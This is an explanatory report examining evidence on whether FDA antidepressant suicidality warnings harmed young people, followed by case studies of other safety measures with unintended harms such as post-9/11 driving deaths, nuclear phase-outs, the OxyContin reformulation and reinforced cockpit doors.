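Three studies found that psychotropic drug poisonings or suicide deaths among young people had been flat or falling before the warnings and rose abruptly afterwards. None of the 11 studies found that mental health care improved or that suicide attempts or deaths declined. Soumerai and colleagues concluded that the warnings might be doing more harm than good and that the FDA should consider replacing the boxed warning with an ordinary one elsewhere on the label. Spielmans and colleagues disagree and consider the boxed warning justified.

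### From warning to harm

The case that the warnings backfired depends on a chain of events, and researchers have better evidence for some links than for others.

| Proposed link | Did researchers observe it? |
|---|---|
| The FDA's announcements led to alarming news coverage | Yes, in an analysis of news stories |
| The alarm made families and doctors wary of treatment | No, they inferred it from the timing |
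| Fewer young people saw a doctor about depression or received a diagnosis | Yes, in health records |
| Fewer took antidepressants, and other treatment did not make up the difference | Yes, in health records |
| Their depression got worse because they went without treatment | No |
| More of them attempted suicide | Partly, through drug poisonings |
| More of them died by suicide | Lu and colleagues detected no change, but the 2024 review reports a rise |

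Fear of the drugs is one possible reason for the second link. Khan and colleagues, who are psychiatric researchers, blame another, doctors' fear of lawsuits. If a patient attempted suicide, a doctor who had prescribed an antidepressant would have to explain why they had disregarded the warning, while a doctor who had not could cite it in their defence. They think doctors also avoided diagnosing major depression because the diagnosis would have obliged them to consider the drugs. A change in diagnoses alone cannot account for the fall in treatment, though, because Lu and colleagues counted prescriptions for everyone in the health plans, whatever their diagnosis.

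The fifth link depends on how much the missing treatment would have helped. Lu and colleagues cite trials in which antidepressants improved young people's mood. Spielmans and colleagues accept that the drugs outperform placebo when clinicians rate depression, but by only 0.2 standard deviations, conventionally considered a small effect. Any patients who stopped seeing a doctor also lost the chance for someone to notice that they were getting worse, and earlier studies found no increase in psychotherapy to compensate.

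Lower antidepressant use should have had some benefit too. In the trials, the drugs caused about two extra cases of suicidality for every 100 young patients. If the same risk applied to the 696 adolescents per 100,000 who went without them, the fall in use would have prevented about 14 cases per 100,000, most of them suicidal thoughts. That is probably an overestimate, because the risk was highest soon after starting treatment and some of the 696 would have been long-term users.

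Lu and colleagues note that population rates cannot show what happened to individual patients. In the same health plans, fewer young people took antidepressants and more needed treatment for poisoning, but nobody knows how many of the poisoned patients would have been taking an antidepressant if the FDA had not issued its warnings.

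## Did the antidepressant warnings cost lives?

The claim that the warnings killed young people dates from 2007, when Robert Gibbons and colleagues published a paper in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*. They reported that the suicide rate among young Americans had risen by 14% between 2003 and 2004, the largest one-year increase since the government began collecting these figures systematically in 1979. They linked the rise to a fall in prescriptions for selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), the group of antidepressants that includes Prozac and paroxetine. Spielmans and colleagues note that other publications had cited the paper 612 times by late 2019.

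The boxed warning can hardly have caused a rise in youth suicide that covered the whole of 2004, because the FDA did not order it until October of that year. The FDA's first advisories came in 2003, but they could have led to deaths through lost treatment only if treatment also fell early. *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* (Whitely, Raven and Jureidini, 2020) says that American SSRI use did not fall significantly until 2005, and that the youth suicide rate went down that year.

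Gibbons and colleagues also forecast that the suicide rate among children under 15 would be 0.11 per 100,000 higher in 2005 than in 2003, or 44 more deaths among 40 million children. No substantial increase appeared. Gibbons conceded this but argued that what mattered was whether the most severely ill children were getting treatment, which national totals cannot show.

The same paper reported that youth suicides in the Netherlands rose by 49% between 2003 and 2005 while prescriptions fell by 22%. There were 34 deaths in 2003 and 51 in 2005. Even if the underlying risk had stayed the same, two such counts would typically differ by about 9, so a difference of 17 is suggestive but could easily be chance.

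### Can drug poisonings stand in for suicide attempts?

Lu and colleagues had better data and a better method, but they used psychotropic drug poisonings as a proxy for suicide attempts. Catherine Barber, Deborah Azrael and Matthew Miller objected in a letter to the journal. The BMJ reported their view that "the evidence shows no increase in suicide attempts or deaths in young people" after the warnings.

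Barber and Miller had worked on the validation study that Lu and colleagues cited in defence of the proxy. In that study, about 80% of these poisonings were suicide attempts in the data from British Columbia, but 67% were in the American data. Lu and colleagues left out the American figure, although their paper was about American patients.

In their *Authors' reply*, Lu, Simon and Soumerai (2014) accepted that the proxy was imperfect. They had checked it in three of their health systems where staff regularly recorded the cause of an injury. Among adolescents, 62% to 80% of the poisonings were intentional overdoses, compared with 35% to 80% across all ages. The proxy picked up only about 30% to 60% of suicide attempts. They argued that missing attempts would make a change harder to detect but would not create a false one. That is correct if the proxy misses about the same share of attempts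 every year.

Poisonings that were not suicide attempts are a bigger problem. Mark Olfson, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, pointed out in Psychiatric News' *Are FDA Antidepressant Warnings Linked to Rise in Youth Suicides?* (2014) that accidental poisonings from stimulants had recently increased a great deal, so the rise might reflect drug misuse. Lu and colleagues found a rise of 21.7% among adolescents, or about 22 extra cases for every 100 poisonings. If 67 of those 100 were suicide attempts, the other 33 would have had to increase to 55, or by about two-thirds, to account for all the extra cases. That is a large increase, but a smaller one could still explain part of the rise.

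Barber and colleagues listed five other data sources that showed no increase in suicide attempts or deaths. Lu and colleagues replied that one of them, a national count of emergency visits for self-harm, seemed to show spikes among 10- to 17-year-olds in 2004 and 2005. They did not rely on it because its data did not go back far enough before the warnings.

Spielmans and colleagues add that antidepressant use among the young fell by less than one percentage point, which they describe as a flat line. But few adolescents took the drugs to begin with, so this drop cut their use by nearly a third.

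### Where the estimate of 6,000 deaths comes from

In a study published in 2014, Lu and colleagues found no change in suicide deaths after the warnings. In 2020 the same research group used death certificates from the whole United States and estimated that the warnings might have caused 2,365 additional suicides among people aged 10 to 19, and 3,593 among those aged 20 to 24, between 2005 and 2010. In their Cato Institute article, Khan and colleagues present these estimates as a count of excess deaths and omit the uncertainty.

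The two results conflict less than they seem to, at least for adolescents. The later study estimated an immediate jump of 0.49 suicides per 100,000 adolescents a year. Among the 1.1 million adolescents in the 2014 study, that would have been about 5 extra deaths a year, too few to detect. The discrepancy is harder to explain for young adults. Their estimated jump was 2.07 per 100,000, or about 29 extra deaths a year among the 1.4 million young adults in the 2014 study, although that group included people up to age 29.

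For the 2020 estimate, the researchers fitted a straight line to suicide rates from 1990 to 2002, left out 2003 and 2004, and compared the rates from 2005 onwards with the extended line. The adolescent rate had been falling by 0.18 per 100,000 a year and was 4.2 in 2002. If it had kept falling at that pace, it would have averaged about 3.2 in 2005–2010. An excess of 2,365 deaths over six years, in a population of 43 million, is 0.92 per 100,000 a year. The actual rate must therefore have averaged about 4.1, almost the same as in 2002.

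So the adolescent suicide rate in those years was no higher than before the warnings, but it had stopped falling. The estimate is the number of deaths that would have been prevented if the rate had kept falling. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the assumption that it would have.

| If the adolescent rate after 2002 would otherwise have … | Expected average rate, 2005–2010 | Approximate excess deaths |
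|---|---|---|
| kept falling by 0.18 a year | 3.2 | 2,400 |
| fallen half as fast | 3.7 | 1,100 |
| stayed at 4.2 | 4.2 | none |

The young adult estimate has the same weakness. The rate for that group was 12.3 in 2002 and 12.4 in 2005, so most of the supposed jump of 2.07 reflects an expected decline that did not occur. The count also starts in 2005, two years before the FDA extended the boxed warning to young adults. The researchers can fairly reply that the original publicity affected young adults too, since their antidepressant use had already fallen by about a quarter.

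The researchers noted that adolescent deaths from accidental injuries kept falling at much the same pace after the decline in suicides stopped, so the change seems to have been specific to suicide. They considered smartphones, the 2007–2009 recession and the opioid epidemic, and thought none of them a likely explanation. These checks are reasonable, but many things can affect suicide rates, and the researchers accepted that a single study of this kind cannot establish causality.

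Khan and colleagues rely on a longer period, pointing out that the suicide rate among 10- to 14-year-olds has tripled since 2001–2005, while the rate among people over 55 rose much less. But even the 2020 study's researchers thought the sharp rise after 2012 was difficult to attribute to one policy. Australia also complicates Khan and colleagues' argument. Its regulator only had companies reword their information leaflets, without a boxed warning, yet Whitely and colleagues report that suicide rates among young Australians rose by about 49% between 2008 and 2018.

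### How the choice of years changes the answer

*Effect of the FDA Black Box Suicidality Warnings for Antidepressants on Suicide* (Plöderl and Hengartner, 2021) applied several kinds of *changepoint analysis* to American suicide rates from 1981 to 2019. These methods search a series for the dates at which its level or trend shifts, whereas Lu's group had specified the date of the change in advance.

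If the warnings had turned a decline into a rise, the trend should have changed in about 2004–2005 for adolescents and 2006–2007 for young adults. In the main analysis, the adolescent trend turned upwards in 2007 and the young adult trend in 2001, before the FDA had issued any warning. A second method gave a probability below 10% for a change at the time of the adolescent warning and about 5% for one at the time of the young adult warning. The 2001 date particularly weakens the estimate of 3,593 deaths, which assumes that the young adult rate would have kept falling.

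Plöderl and Hengartner give another reason to doubt that the warnings caused the 2007 upturn in suicides. Warnings could raise the suicide rate only indirectly, by keeping people from treatment, but antidepressant use among adolescents began rising again in the same year as the suicide rate.

Their analysis has limits. The different methods often disagreed about when the trend had changed, and some found no changepoints. A search through every year is also less likely to detect a modest effect than a test of one date chosen beforehand. Plöderl and Hengartner say they cannot rule out a harmful effect, but that any effect was too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. At a rate of 4.2 per 100,000, about 1,800 American adolescents died by suicide each year, and chance would typically move that total by about 40. If the warnings led to an extra 40 deaths a year, that would be a terrible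 result but very hard to detect.

In smaller countries the choice of years matters even more. Göran Isacsson and Johan Ahlner called the rise in Swedish youth suicides from 43 in 2003 to 59 in 2007 "remarkable". Spielmans and colleagues point out that the number had also jumped from 29 to 46 between 1998 and 1999, and from 30 to 47 between 2001 and 2002, when antidepressant use was not falling. Someone who picked only those years could have made a misleading case that antidepressants cause suicide.

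Laurence Katz and colleagues found a statistically significant rise in youth suicides in the province of Manitoba after the Canadian warnings. But between 2003 and 2005, Aboriginal young people accounted for 74% to 85% of the deaths, and Spielmans and colleagues think few of them would have been taking antidepressants even without the warnings. If so, the rise in deaths was mostly among people unaffected by the fall in treatment.

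Britain is a better test because treatment fell further there. Prescriptions to young people dropped by 40% to 50% between 2003 and 2005. Benedict Wheeler and colleagues found that the suicide rate among 12- to 17-year-olds in England and Wales, which had been declining since 1993, continued on the same trend. The trend in hospital admissions for self-harm didn't change either. The researchers had only about two years of suicide data after the warning, so they could have missed a small or delayed effect. Still, if the loss of antidepressants had caused a surge in deaths, Britain is one of the places where it should have appeared.

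### The case that the warning is justified

Besides criticizing other studies, Spielmans and colleagues argue that the drugs cause suicidality in some young people, that doctors responded sensibly to the warning, and that the patients who most needed treatment kept it.

For the first point they rely mainly on randomised trials, including a US government-funded one that they regard as better run than the drug companies' own. That trial, the Treatment for Adolescents with Depression Study, assigned 439 depressed adolescents to Prozac, placebo, cognitive behavioural therapy (a talking treatment), or both Prozac and therapy. In the first 12 weeks, 9.2% of those on Prozac alone had a suicidal event, compared with 2.7% on placebo and under 5% in each of the other two groups.

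A later paper from the same trial reported 12 suicidal events in the placebo group instead of 3. Nine of those 12 patients were taking an SSRI when the event occurred, having started it after leaving the placebo treatment. Spielmans and colleagues criticise the trial's researchers for counting these nine under placebo, which made the drug look safer than it was.

On the second and third points they cite two studies of who lost treatment. Kafali and colleagues used a national survey of families and found that antidepressant use among 5- to 17-year-olds fell from about 2.25% to 1.75% after the warning, then returned to its earlier level by 2009. It did not fall among children whose parents described them as severely impaired. Satish Valluri and colleagues followed 40,309 young people with newly diagnosed depression. The share who received an antidepressant within six months fell from 42% to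 35%, but there was no significant fall among those with major depressive disorder, the more serious diagnosis. The share who received psychotherapy rose slightly, from 64% to 67%.

If doctors mainly stopped prescribing to children with milder illness, the warning may have worked much as the FDA intended. In *Black Box Warning Did Not Cause Increased Suicides*, Spielmans and Parry (2021) made this argument their main reply to the estimate of excess deaths.

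The second study has a serious limitation, however, because it included only young people with a diagnosis, and diagnoses of depression also fell abruptly after the warnings. A teenager whose parents never took them to a doctor would not be in the records. The family survey avoids this problem because it sampled the whole population, but parents' ratings of general impairment are a crude guide to suicide risk. The two sides also disagree about how long the dip lasted, since Lu and colleagues found only a partial recovery by 2010.

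Evidence from later years is weaker still. Whitely and colleagues found that antidepressant use by young Australians rose by about 66% between 2008 and 2018, while suicides also rose. They think this fits the FDA's warning better than it fits the claims of the warning's critics. But use may have risen less than that, because the official count began to include cheaper prescriptions in 2011–12. More young people may also have become depressed, which would increase both prescriptions and suicides. Whitely and colleagues can't separate these explanations any better than Gibbons could. Spielmans and colleagues accept that this kind of evidence is weak whichever side it supports, and argue only that people who trust it when it favours antidepressants should also trust it when it doesn't.

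Goodman and Storch (2020) take a middle position in their commentary. Wayne Goodman had chaired the FDA committee that recommended the boxed warning. He and Storch agree that prescribers have a duty to warn patients, but they cite evidence that prescribing fell substantially and psychotherapy did not increase to replace it. They stress that the committee never meant to discourage appropriate treatment, and they think the benefits of antidepressants greatly outweigh the risks for most of these patients.

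### What studies of individual patients add

Much of this dispute concerns national or regional totals. Studies that follow individual patients can at least compare those who took antidepressants with those who did not.

Dawson and Pies (*What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, 2026) reviewed 13 studies, most with data on each patient. They concluded that antidepressants seem to protect adults overall, and that the studies show no increase in suicide deaths among younger people. Nine of the 13 measured serious outcomes such as hospital treatment or death, which avoids counting a passing thought and a suicide attempt as the same event.

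The main difficulty with such studies is that doctors give antidepressants to people already at higher risk of suicide, so the illness may be the cause of any additional suicides among those taking the drugs. Olfson and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by studying only young people who had been in hospital with severe depression. Those on antidepressants were still more likely to attempt suicide, with an odds ratio of 1.52. For deaths the odds ratio was 15.62, but it was based on only eight suicides, and the confidence interval ran from 1.65 to infinity. Doctors may also have prescribed more often to the most desperate of these patients.

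Randomised trials remove that bias, but they usually exclude actively suicidal patients, and their results can depend on how they measure suicidality. In the paroxetine trials, 3.4% of young patients on the drug had a suicidal event, compared with 0.9% on placebo, but the suicide question on the standard depression questionnaires showed no difference between the groups. Spielmans and colleagues therefore distrust a reanalysis by Gibbons that used a similar question and found no significant increase in risk.

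*Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs), Childhood and Adolescent Depression, and Suicidality* (Kaur and Memon, 2025) reviewed eight studies of patients with major depression. It found a small increase in suicidality among young people taking SSRIs, mostly early in treatment. The randomised trials had conflicting results. Combining the drugs with therapy tended to produce better outcomes.

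None of this tests the effect of the warning. Lu and colleagues told their critics that even proof that the drugs increase suicide attempts would not show that an FDA warning reduces them. Whether the warning caused deaths depends on who was deterred and what care they got instead, so proof that the drugs save lives would not settle that question either.

### Both claims can be true

Antidepressants can make some young people suicidal early in treatment, and the warning may also have deterred others from treatment that would have helped them. People often argue as though only one of these could be true.

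Suppose 1,000 depressed teenagers would all take an antidepressant if nobody warned them. The drug would make 20 of them suicidal, the same rate as in the FDA's trials. If none took it, 30 would become suicidal because their depression continued. The drug would therefore reduce the total from 30 to 20, even though it would harm some of the people who took it.

Now suppose a warning deters 300 of the 1,000. Nine of them become suicidal from untreated depression, whereas the drug would have made six suicidal, so the warning has caused three extra cases. Among the 700 who still take the drug, 14 would become suicidal because of it. If the warning helps doctors catch half of those reactions in time, it prevents seven cases and does more good than harm. But if doctors monitor patients no more closely than before, it prevents none and has backfired.

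The benefit of the real warning also depended on closer monitoring, and the only study of monitoring in the 2024 review found no improvement. Goodman and Storch describe the FDA's analysis of 372 trials with nearly 100,000 participants, which found that antidepressants increased suicidality in people under 25 but reduced it in older people. Adults 25 and older who gave up treatment because of a warning about children therefore lost a drug that, on average, reduced their suicidality.

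### What regulators say now

When Khan and colleagues sent their concerns to the FDA, the agency defended the boxed warning as a way to stop doctors from raising the dose when the drug itself may be making a patient suicidal. It concluded that "this risk of mismanagement justifies the prominence of a boxed warning."

That is a plausible reason to tell doctors about the reaction, but it does not answer the objection that the warning also deters people from treatment. Khan and colleagues would move the information to the label's ordinary "Warnings and Precautions" section, as the FDA has done with some boxed warnings on other drugs. As a recent example of the message being distorted, Dawson and Pies cite the US health secretary telling Congress that the box warns of homicidal behaviour, which it does not.

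Britain, by contrast, is adding warnings. In October 2026 its medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), announced a new boxed warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour for the leaflets inside antidepressant packs. It also expects companies to add a card to each pack that explains when and how to get help. From 2027, patients will receive a separate safety leaflet at their first appointment to discuss antidepressants, and people already taking the drugs will get it too.

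Patients and families had complained that the existing leaflets did not communicate the risks well enough. An expert group met from May 2024 to July 2025 to consider this, according to the MHRA's *Antidepressants* (2026), a notice to health professionals. The group heard from patients and families and compared their views with research published since 2019. Both the 2020 study of suicide deaths and the 2024 review by Soumerai and colleagues date from that period.

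The MHRA was clearly aware that the new warning might lead some people to go without treatment. Its chief safety officer, Alison Cave, said that "the aim is not to discourage use" and urged patients not to stop their medicine without talking to a health professional. But the announcement includes no estimate of how many people might refuse or abandon treatment because of the warning, and no plan to find out. This does not prove that the experts ignored the question, which may be covered in the detailed assessment report the MHRA published at the same time.

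The British measures may deter fewer people than the American ones did. Patients receive the leaflet with the new box after a doctor has prescribed the drug, and the separate safety leaflet will describe the benefits of treatment as well as the risks. But the American experience suggests that many families react to news coverage, which the MHRA can't control.

### How strong is each link?

Nobody has shown that the American warnings caused or prevented deaths. The evidence is good for the warnings' first effects, but gets steadily worse for the later steps that would link them to deaths.

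| Claim | Strength of the evidence | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Antidepressants make some young people suicidal early in treatment | Strong | Pooled randomised trials with blind classification of events, though some later trials found no difference |
| The warnings and the publicity reduced diagnosis and treatment | Fairly strong | Abrupt falls in several sets of records, but treatment also fell among adults the warnings did not cover |
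| The people who lost treatment needed it | Uncertain | Severely impaired children seem to have kept their drugs, but some studies miss people who never saw a doctor |
| Suicide attempts increased as a result | Weak | The main evidence is a proxy that includes accidents and misses many attempts |
| Suicide deaths increased as a result | Very weak | The estimate assumes that an earlier decline would have continued, and Britain saw no rise after a larger fall in treatment |
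| Doctors monitored young patients more closely | No good evidence | The one study in the 2024 review found no improvement |

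## In what other ways have safety rules done harm?

If the antidepressant warnings harmed patients, they did so by putting people off a treatment that would have helped them. Measures in other fields have similarly pushed people from one danger towards another. A safety measure can also make people less careful, create a new hazard, or lead professionals to protect themselves instead of the people they serve. Researchers have measured some of these effects well, but several of the best-known stories rest on weak evidence.

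### Driving instead of flying

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans avoided flying, and some drove instead, which is far more dangerous per mile. Over the following year, about 1,500 to 1,600 more people died on American roads than expected from earlier years, roughly six times as many as died aboard the four hijacked planes.

Road deaths also vary with weather and road conditions, so comparisons with earlier years can mislead. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, adjusted for these factors and for existing trends. They attributed 327 driving deaths a month in late 2001 to travellers' response to the attacks, and up to 2,300 in total as the effect faded.

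No record shows that the people who died would otherwise have flown. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* examines whether the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who had blamed the deaths on fear of flying, committed the *ecological fallacy*, drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for whole groups. Su and colleagues argued instead that stress had made people drive worse. They found that road deaths had risen only in the north-east, where people were not driving significantly more but police were issuing more citations for drink and drugs.

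*9/11, Act II* (Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer, 2012), a more detailed regional analysis, found that increases in driving best explained the regional differences in road deaths. This supports the explanation that more people died on the roads because they drove instead of flying, though stress may also have contributed. However, *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* found no matching rise in fatal road accidents when Spaniards avoided trains after the 2004 Madrid train bombings.

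Most of the extra American road deaths in late 2001 cannot be blamed on safety rules, because people were reacting to the attacks. To find the effect of the new airport security, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007), in *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures*, compared airports that introduced it at different times. Travellers everywhere had heard about the attacks, so a drop in passengers after each airport's start date was probably due to the security measures, not fear.

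Blalock and colleagues found that screening checked baggage cut passenger numbers by about 6%, and by about 9% on flights from the 50 busiest airports. Replacing private passenger screeners with federal employees had little effect. Some of the lost passengers must have driven instead and others must have stayed at home, so the number of extra road deaths is much less certain than the drop in passengers. Nobody knows how many attacks the screening prevented either, so there is no good estimate of its net effect.

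### Coal and cold homes instead of nuclear power

In March 2011 a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Over the next 14 months Japan took all its reactors out of service, and Germany permanently closed eight of its 17 within a few months. Fear helped bring about these decisions, but the harms that researchers have studied, such as higher household bills, came from the loss of the reactors' electricity.

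Japanese power companies replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuels, which cost more. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that in regions where electricity prices rose more, people used less electricity and more died in very cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with about 28% of Japan's population.

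The government also asked people to save electricity, with targets that varied by region and year. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) used these differences to estimate the effect of the campaigns. Deaths increased significantly, especially on extremely hot days, mainly because people used less air conditioning. The news site Context reported an estimate of 7,710 premature heat-related deaths a year from 2011 to 2015, mostly among elderly people. That would be about 0.6% of all deaths in Japan.

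Both approaches assume that regions with bigger price rises or stricter targets would otherwise have had similar trends in deaths to other regions. That assumption is less secure because the disaster itself disrupted some regions much more than others. The government could have asked for the same savings while telling elderly people to keep their air conditioning on, so the heat deaths were not an inevitable result of closing the reactors.

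In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) studied the ten reactors that closed between 2011 and 2017. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly records of electricity production, demand, weather and fuel prices, then used it to predict how much each power plant would have produced with and without the closures.

The closures cut nuclear production by an average of 53.2 terawatt-hours a year, or 38%. Hard coal plants produced 28.5 terawatt-hours more, gas plants 8.3 more, and net imports rose by 10.2. Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the extra air pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year. They put the total cost of the policy at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from those deaths, which they valued at $7.9 million each.

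The number of deaths is an estimate that depends on the method. When Jarvis and colleagues used readings from pollution monitors near the plants instead of reported emissions, their estimate of the cost of the deaths fell from $8.7 billion to $4.3 billion a year, which implies about 540 deaths a year. However, this estimate assumed that pollution affected only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant. In the published paper, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) gave a lower range for the total cost of the phase-out, €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

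A separate preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, estimates 5,800 avoidable deaths. That is about 480 a year if they are spread evenly over the 12 years from the first closures to the last.

Crediting the phase-out with encouraging investment in wind and solar power, as its supporters can, lowers its estimated air pollution cost only from $8.7 billion to $7.6 billion. Jarvis and colleagues calculated the lower figure by assuming that, without the phase-out, Germany would have produced 30 terawatt-hours less renewable electricity a year by 2017.

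The closures also removed the risk of a German Fukushima. At $12 billion a year, the phase-out would cost about $250 billion over 21 years, while the highest estimates of the cost of the Fukushima accident are around $750 billion. The phase-out would therefore break even if it prevented an accident that had a one in three chance of happening:

**$250 billion ÷ $750 billion = 0.33**

The true chance was probably far lower. Jarvis and colleagues cite one estimate that the world's reactors have a 50% chance of an accident at least as bad as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of those reactors, so its share of the risk would be at most a 1% chance over 21 years. Even at the low end of the published range, €3 billion a year, the accident would need a probability of about one in ten.

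A government could still accept steady deaths from pollution to rule out a catastrophic nuclear accident. Most Germans seem content with that choice, since 81% supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) suggests that they support it partly because pollution deaths are hard to attribute to particular power plants, whereas the danger of a nuclear accident is easy to picture.

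### Heroin instead of OxyContin

OxyContin is an opioid painkiller that releases its dose over 12 hours. People who misused it could crush the pill to get the whole dose at once, so in 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, introduced a version that was hard to crush or dissolve and stopped shipping the old one. The change followed years of deaths rather than a single incident, unlike most reactive safeguards. Purdue also had commercial reasons for it, as the title of *Purdue’s development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition* indicates.

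Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014, as the new pill's designers intended. Over the same period, deaths involving heroin rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. In a small survey of 153 OxyContin users, a third had replaced it with another drug, and 70% of those had switched to heroin. Only 3% said they had stopped abusing drugs.

Many American policies on opioids changed at about this time, so the national trend cannot show which of them mattered. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states instead. The new pill should have had the biggest effect where OxyContin misuse had been most common. A later paper on the same question, *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2021), writes this comparison as:

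**Y = state + year + δ × (earlier OxyContin misuse) + θ × (earlier painkiller misuse) + error**

Y is the number of overdose deaths per 100,000 people in a given state and year. The "state" term covers lasting differences between states, and the "year" term covers anything that affected the whole country equally. The analysis estimates a separate δ for each year. If δ is near zero before 2010 and rises afterwards, deaths grew fastest in the states where people had misused OxyContin the most. The last part of the formula is there to separate the effect of OxyContin misuse from that of painkiller misuse in general.

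Alpert and colleagues found almost no difference in heroin deaths before 2010 between states with high and low OxyContin misuse, but a gap opened in the year after the pill was changed. Each percentage-point fall in OxyContin misuse led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people, which would account for up to 80% of the national rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. But fewer people died from other opioids, so by this estimate the new pill neither raised nor lowered total overdose deaths.

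Alpert told the American Economic Association that the new version might still help later if fewer people started misusing opioids. But when Powell and Pacula extended the data to 2017, they found that states where OxyContin misuse had been more common had larger increases in deaths involving cocaine and fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid. They concluded that the shift to illegal drugs had helped illegal drug markets grow and had raised the total overdose rate. If they are right, the new version was merely ineffective in its first few years but later caused harm. The later result is less certain, because over a longer period it is more likely that fentanyl reached some states sooner for unrelated reasons.

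Other researchers doubt that the new pill was the main cause even of the early rise in heroin deaths. Heroin use began rising before 2010, although Alpert and colleagues reply that this cannot explain the abrupt change that year. Most of the opioid tablets that drug companies shipped to West Virginia between 2006 and 2014 were not OxyContin. Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, tested which date best fitted the shift from prescription opioids to illegal ones. The third quarter of 2011, when total shipments began to fall, fitted better than the new pill's introduction a year earlier.

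That result depends on how the researchers measured shipments. Measured by the total strength of the drugs rather than the number of tablets, shipments peaked in late 2012, a date that fitted the data less well than the date of the new pill. The dispute is mostly about which restriction drove people to illegal drugs. In both explanations, users substituted one drug for another in response to what they could get, so neither depends on public fear.

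### Taking less care

Risk compensation also occurs outside driving. For example, parents who trust a bottle's safety cap may leave the bottle within a child's reach. In 1975, Peltzman tested the idea on the US car safety rules of the 1960s, which required seat belts, padded dashboards and other protection. He estimated how the road death rate had depended on factors such as income, alcohol and the number of young drivers from 1947 to 1965, then used the result to predict the rate for 1966 to 1972.

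The actual death rate was about what Peltzman had predicted. Fewer people had died inside cars than he expected, but more pedestrians had, and he concluded that drivers had offset their extra protection by driving more dangerously.

The argument depends on the prediction being right. Leon Robertson objected that Peltzman's study did not properly separate the cars covered by the rules from other vehicles. In 1981 he published a comparison of regulated and unregulated vehicles, and estimated that the federal standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths between 1975 and 1978.

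For seat belts, simple arithmetic shows how large the response would have to be. According to the US road safety regulator, a lap and shoulder belt cuts a front-seat occupant's risk of death by about 45%. Suppose that 80 of every 100 road deaths are people in cars, that none of them wore a belt before, and that all of them do now. The other 20 are pedestrians and cyclists, whom belts do not protect. If driving stayed the same, deaths would fall from 100 to 64. Dangerous crashes would have to increase by 56% to bring the total back to 100:

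**(80 × 0.55 + 20) × 1.56 = 100**

Pedestrians and cyclists would be worse off after any increase at all.

Later research has not found a response nearly that large. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) examined seat-belt use in every American state and found that greater use reduced total road deaths, though by less than the government had assumed. They found no significant evidence that people wearing belts drove less carefully. In an earlier experiment with go-karts, Fredrick Streff and Scott Geller found that people who began without a belt drove faster once they put one on. So wearing a belt may well make people drive less carefully, but the effect seems too small to cancel the benefit of seat belts.

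In 1972 the United States began to require child-resistant caps on aspirin bottles. W. Kip Viscusi (1984) found that deaths from aspirin poisoning among young children did not fall faster than expected from the earlier trend. Poisonings from other painkillers, which did not yet need the caps, increased. He blamed a "lulling effect", in which parents became less careful with medicines in general, and estimated that it caused about 3,500 extra child poisonings a year. Some parents also left the caps off because they were hard to open.

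Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the agency that enforces the packaging rules, later reached a much more favourable conclusion. He adjusted for aspirin use, which was falling for other reasons, and attributed a 34% reduction in child aspirin deaths to the caps. For prescription drugs taken by mouth, he estimated a 45% reduction, or about 460 fewer deaths between 1974 and 1992.

Rodgers's employer had an interest in the result, but he counted deaths, while Viscusi's estimate of extra harm counted poisonings, most of which are not fatal. Viscusi's estimate also depends on why poisonings from the other painkillers rose. Families were buying more of them instead of aspirin, which could have increased poisonings even if parents were just as careful as before.

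### When the safeguard is itself dangerous

After the September 11 hijackers got into the cockpits, regulators required airlines to fit reinforced doors that people in the cabin could not force open. On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit and could not get back in. The co-pilot, alone at the controls, deliberately crashed the plane, killing all 150 people aboard.

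French investigators confirmed that the door had kept the captain out. A crew member could request entry with an emergency code, but the person inside could deny the request, because a hijacker might force someone to reveal the code. The door's designers had assumed that the danger would come from the cabin. Always letting the captain in would make the door less useful against hijackers, but preventing all entry from outside would be dangerous if both pilots fell unconscious.

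Even so, the crash is weak evidence against reinforced doors. Pilots had deliberately crashed airliners before the doors existed, and nobody can be sure that the captain would have stopped this one. The attacks of 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, about 20 times as many as died on the Germanwings flight. If the doors prevent at least one such attack for every 20 crashes like Germanwings, they cause no more deaths than they prevent. Mark Stewart and John Mueller estimated in 2008 that the doors cost about $800,000 per life saved, although this depends on a guess about how many attacks would otherwise have happened.

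Within days of the crash, European regulators responded with another safeguard, recommending that two people stay in the cockpit at all times. German airlines dropped the practice in 2017, arguing that it had not made flights safer and that it kept the cockpit door open for longer.

The steamship *Eastland* is an older and more doubtful case. More than 1,500 people died on the *Titanic* in 1912, partly because it carried lifeboats for only about half of those aboard. In March 1915 the United States passed a law requiring ships to carry more lifeboats. The *Eastland* had recently taken on extra lifeboats and rafts when it rolled over beside a dock in Chicago that July, as passengers were boarding for a company picnic, and 844 people died.

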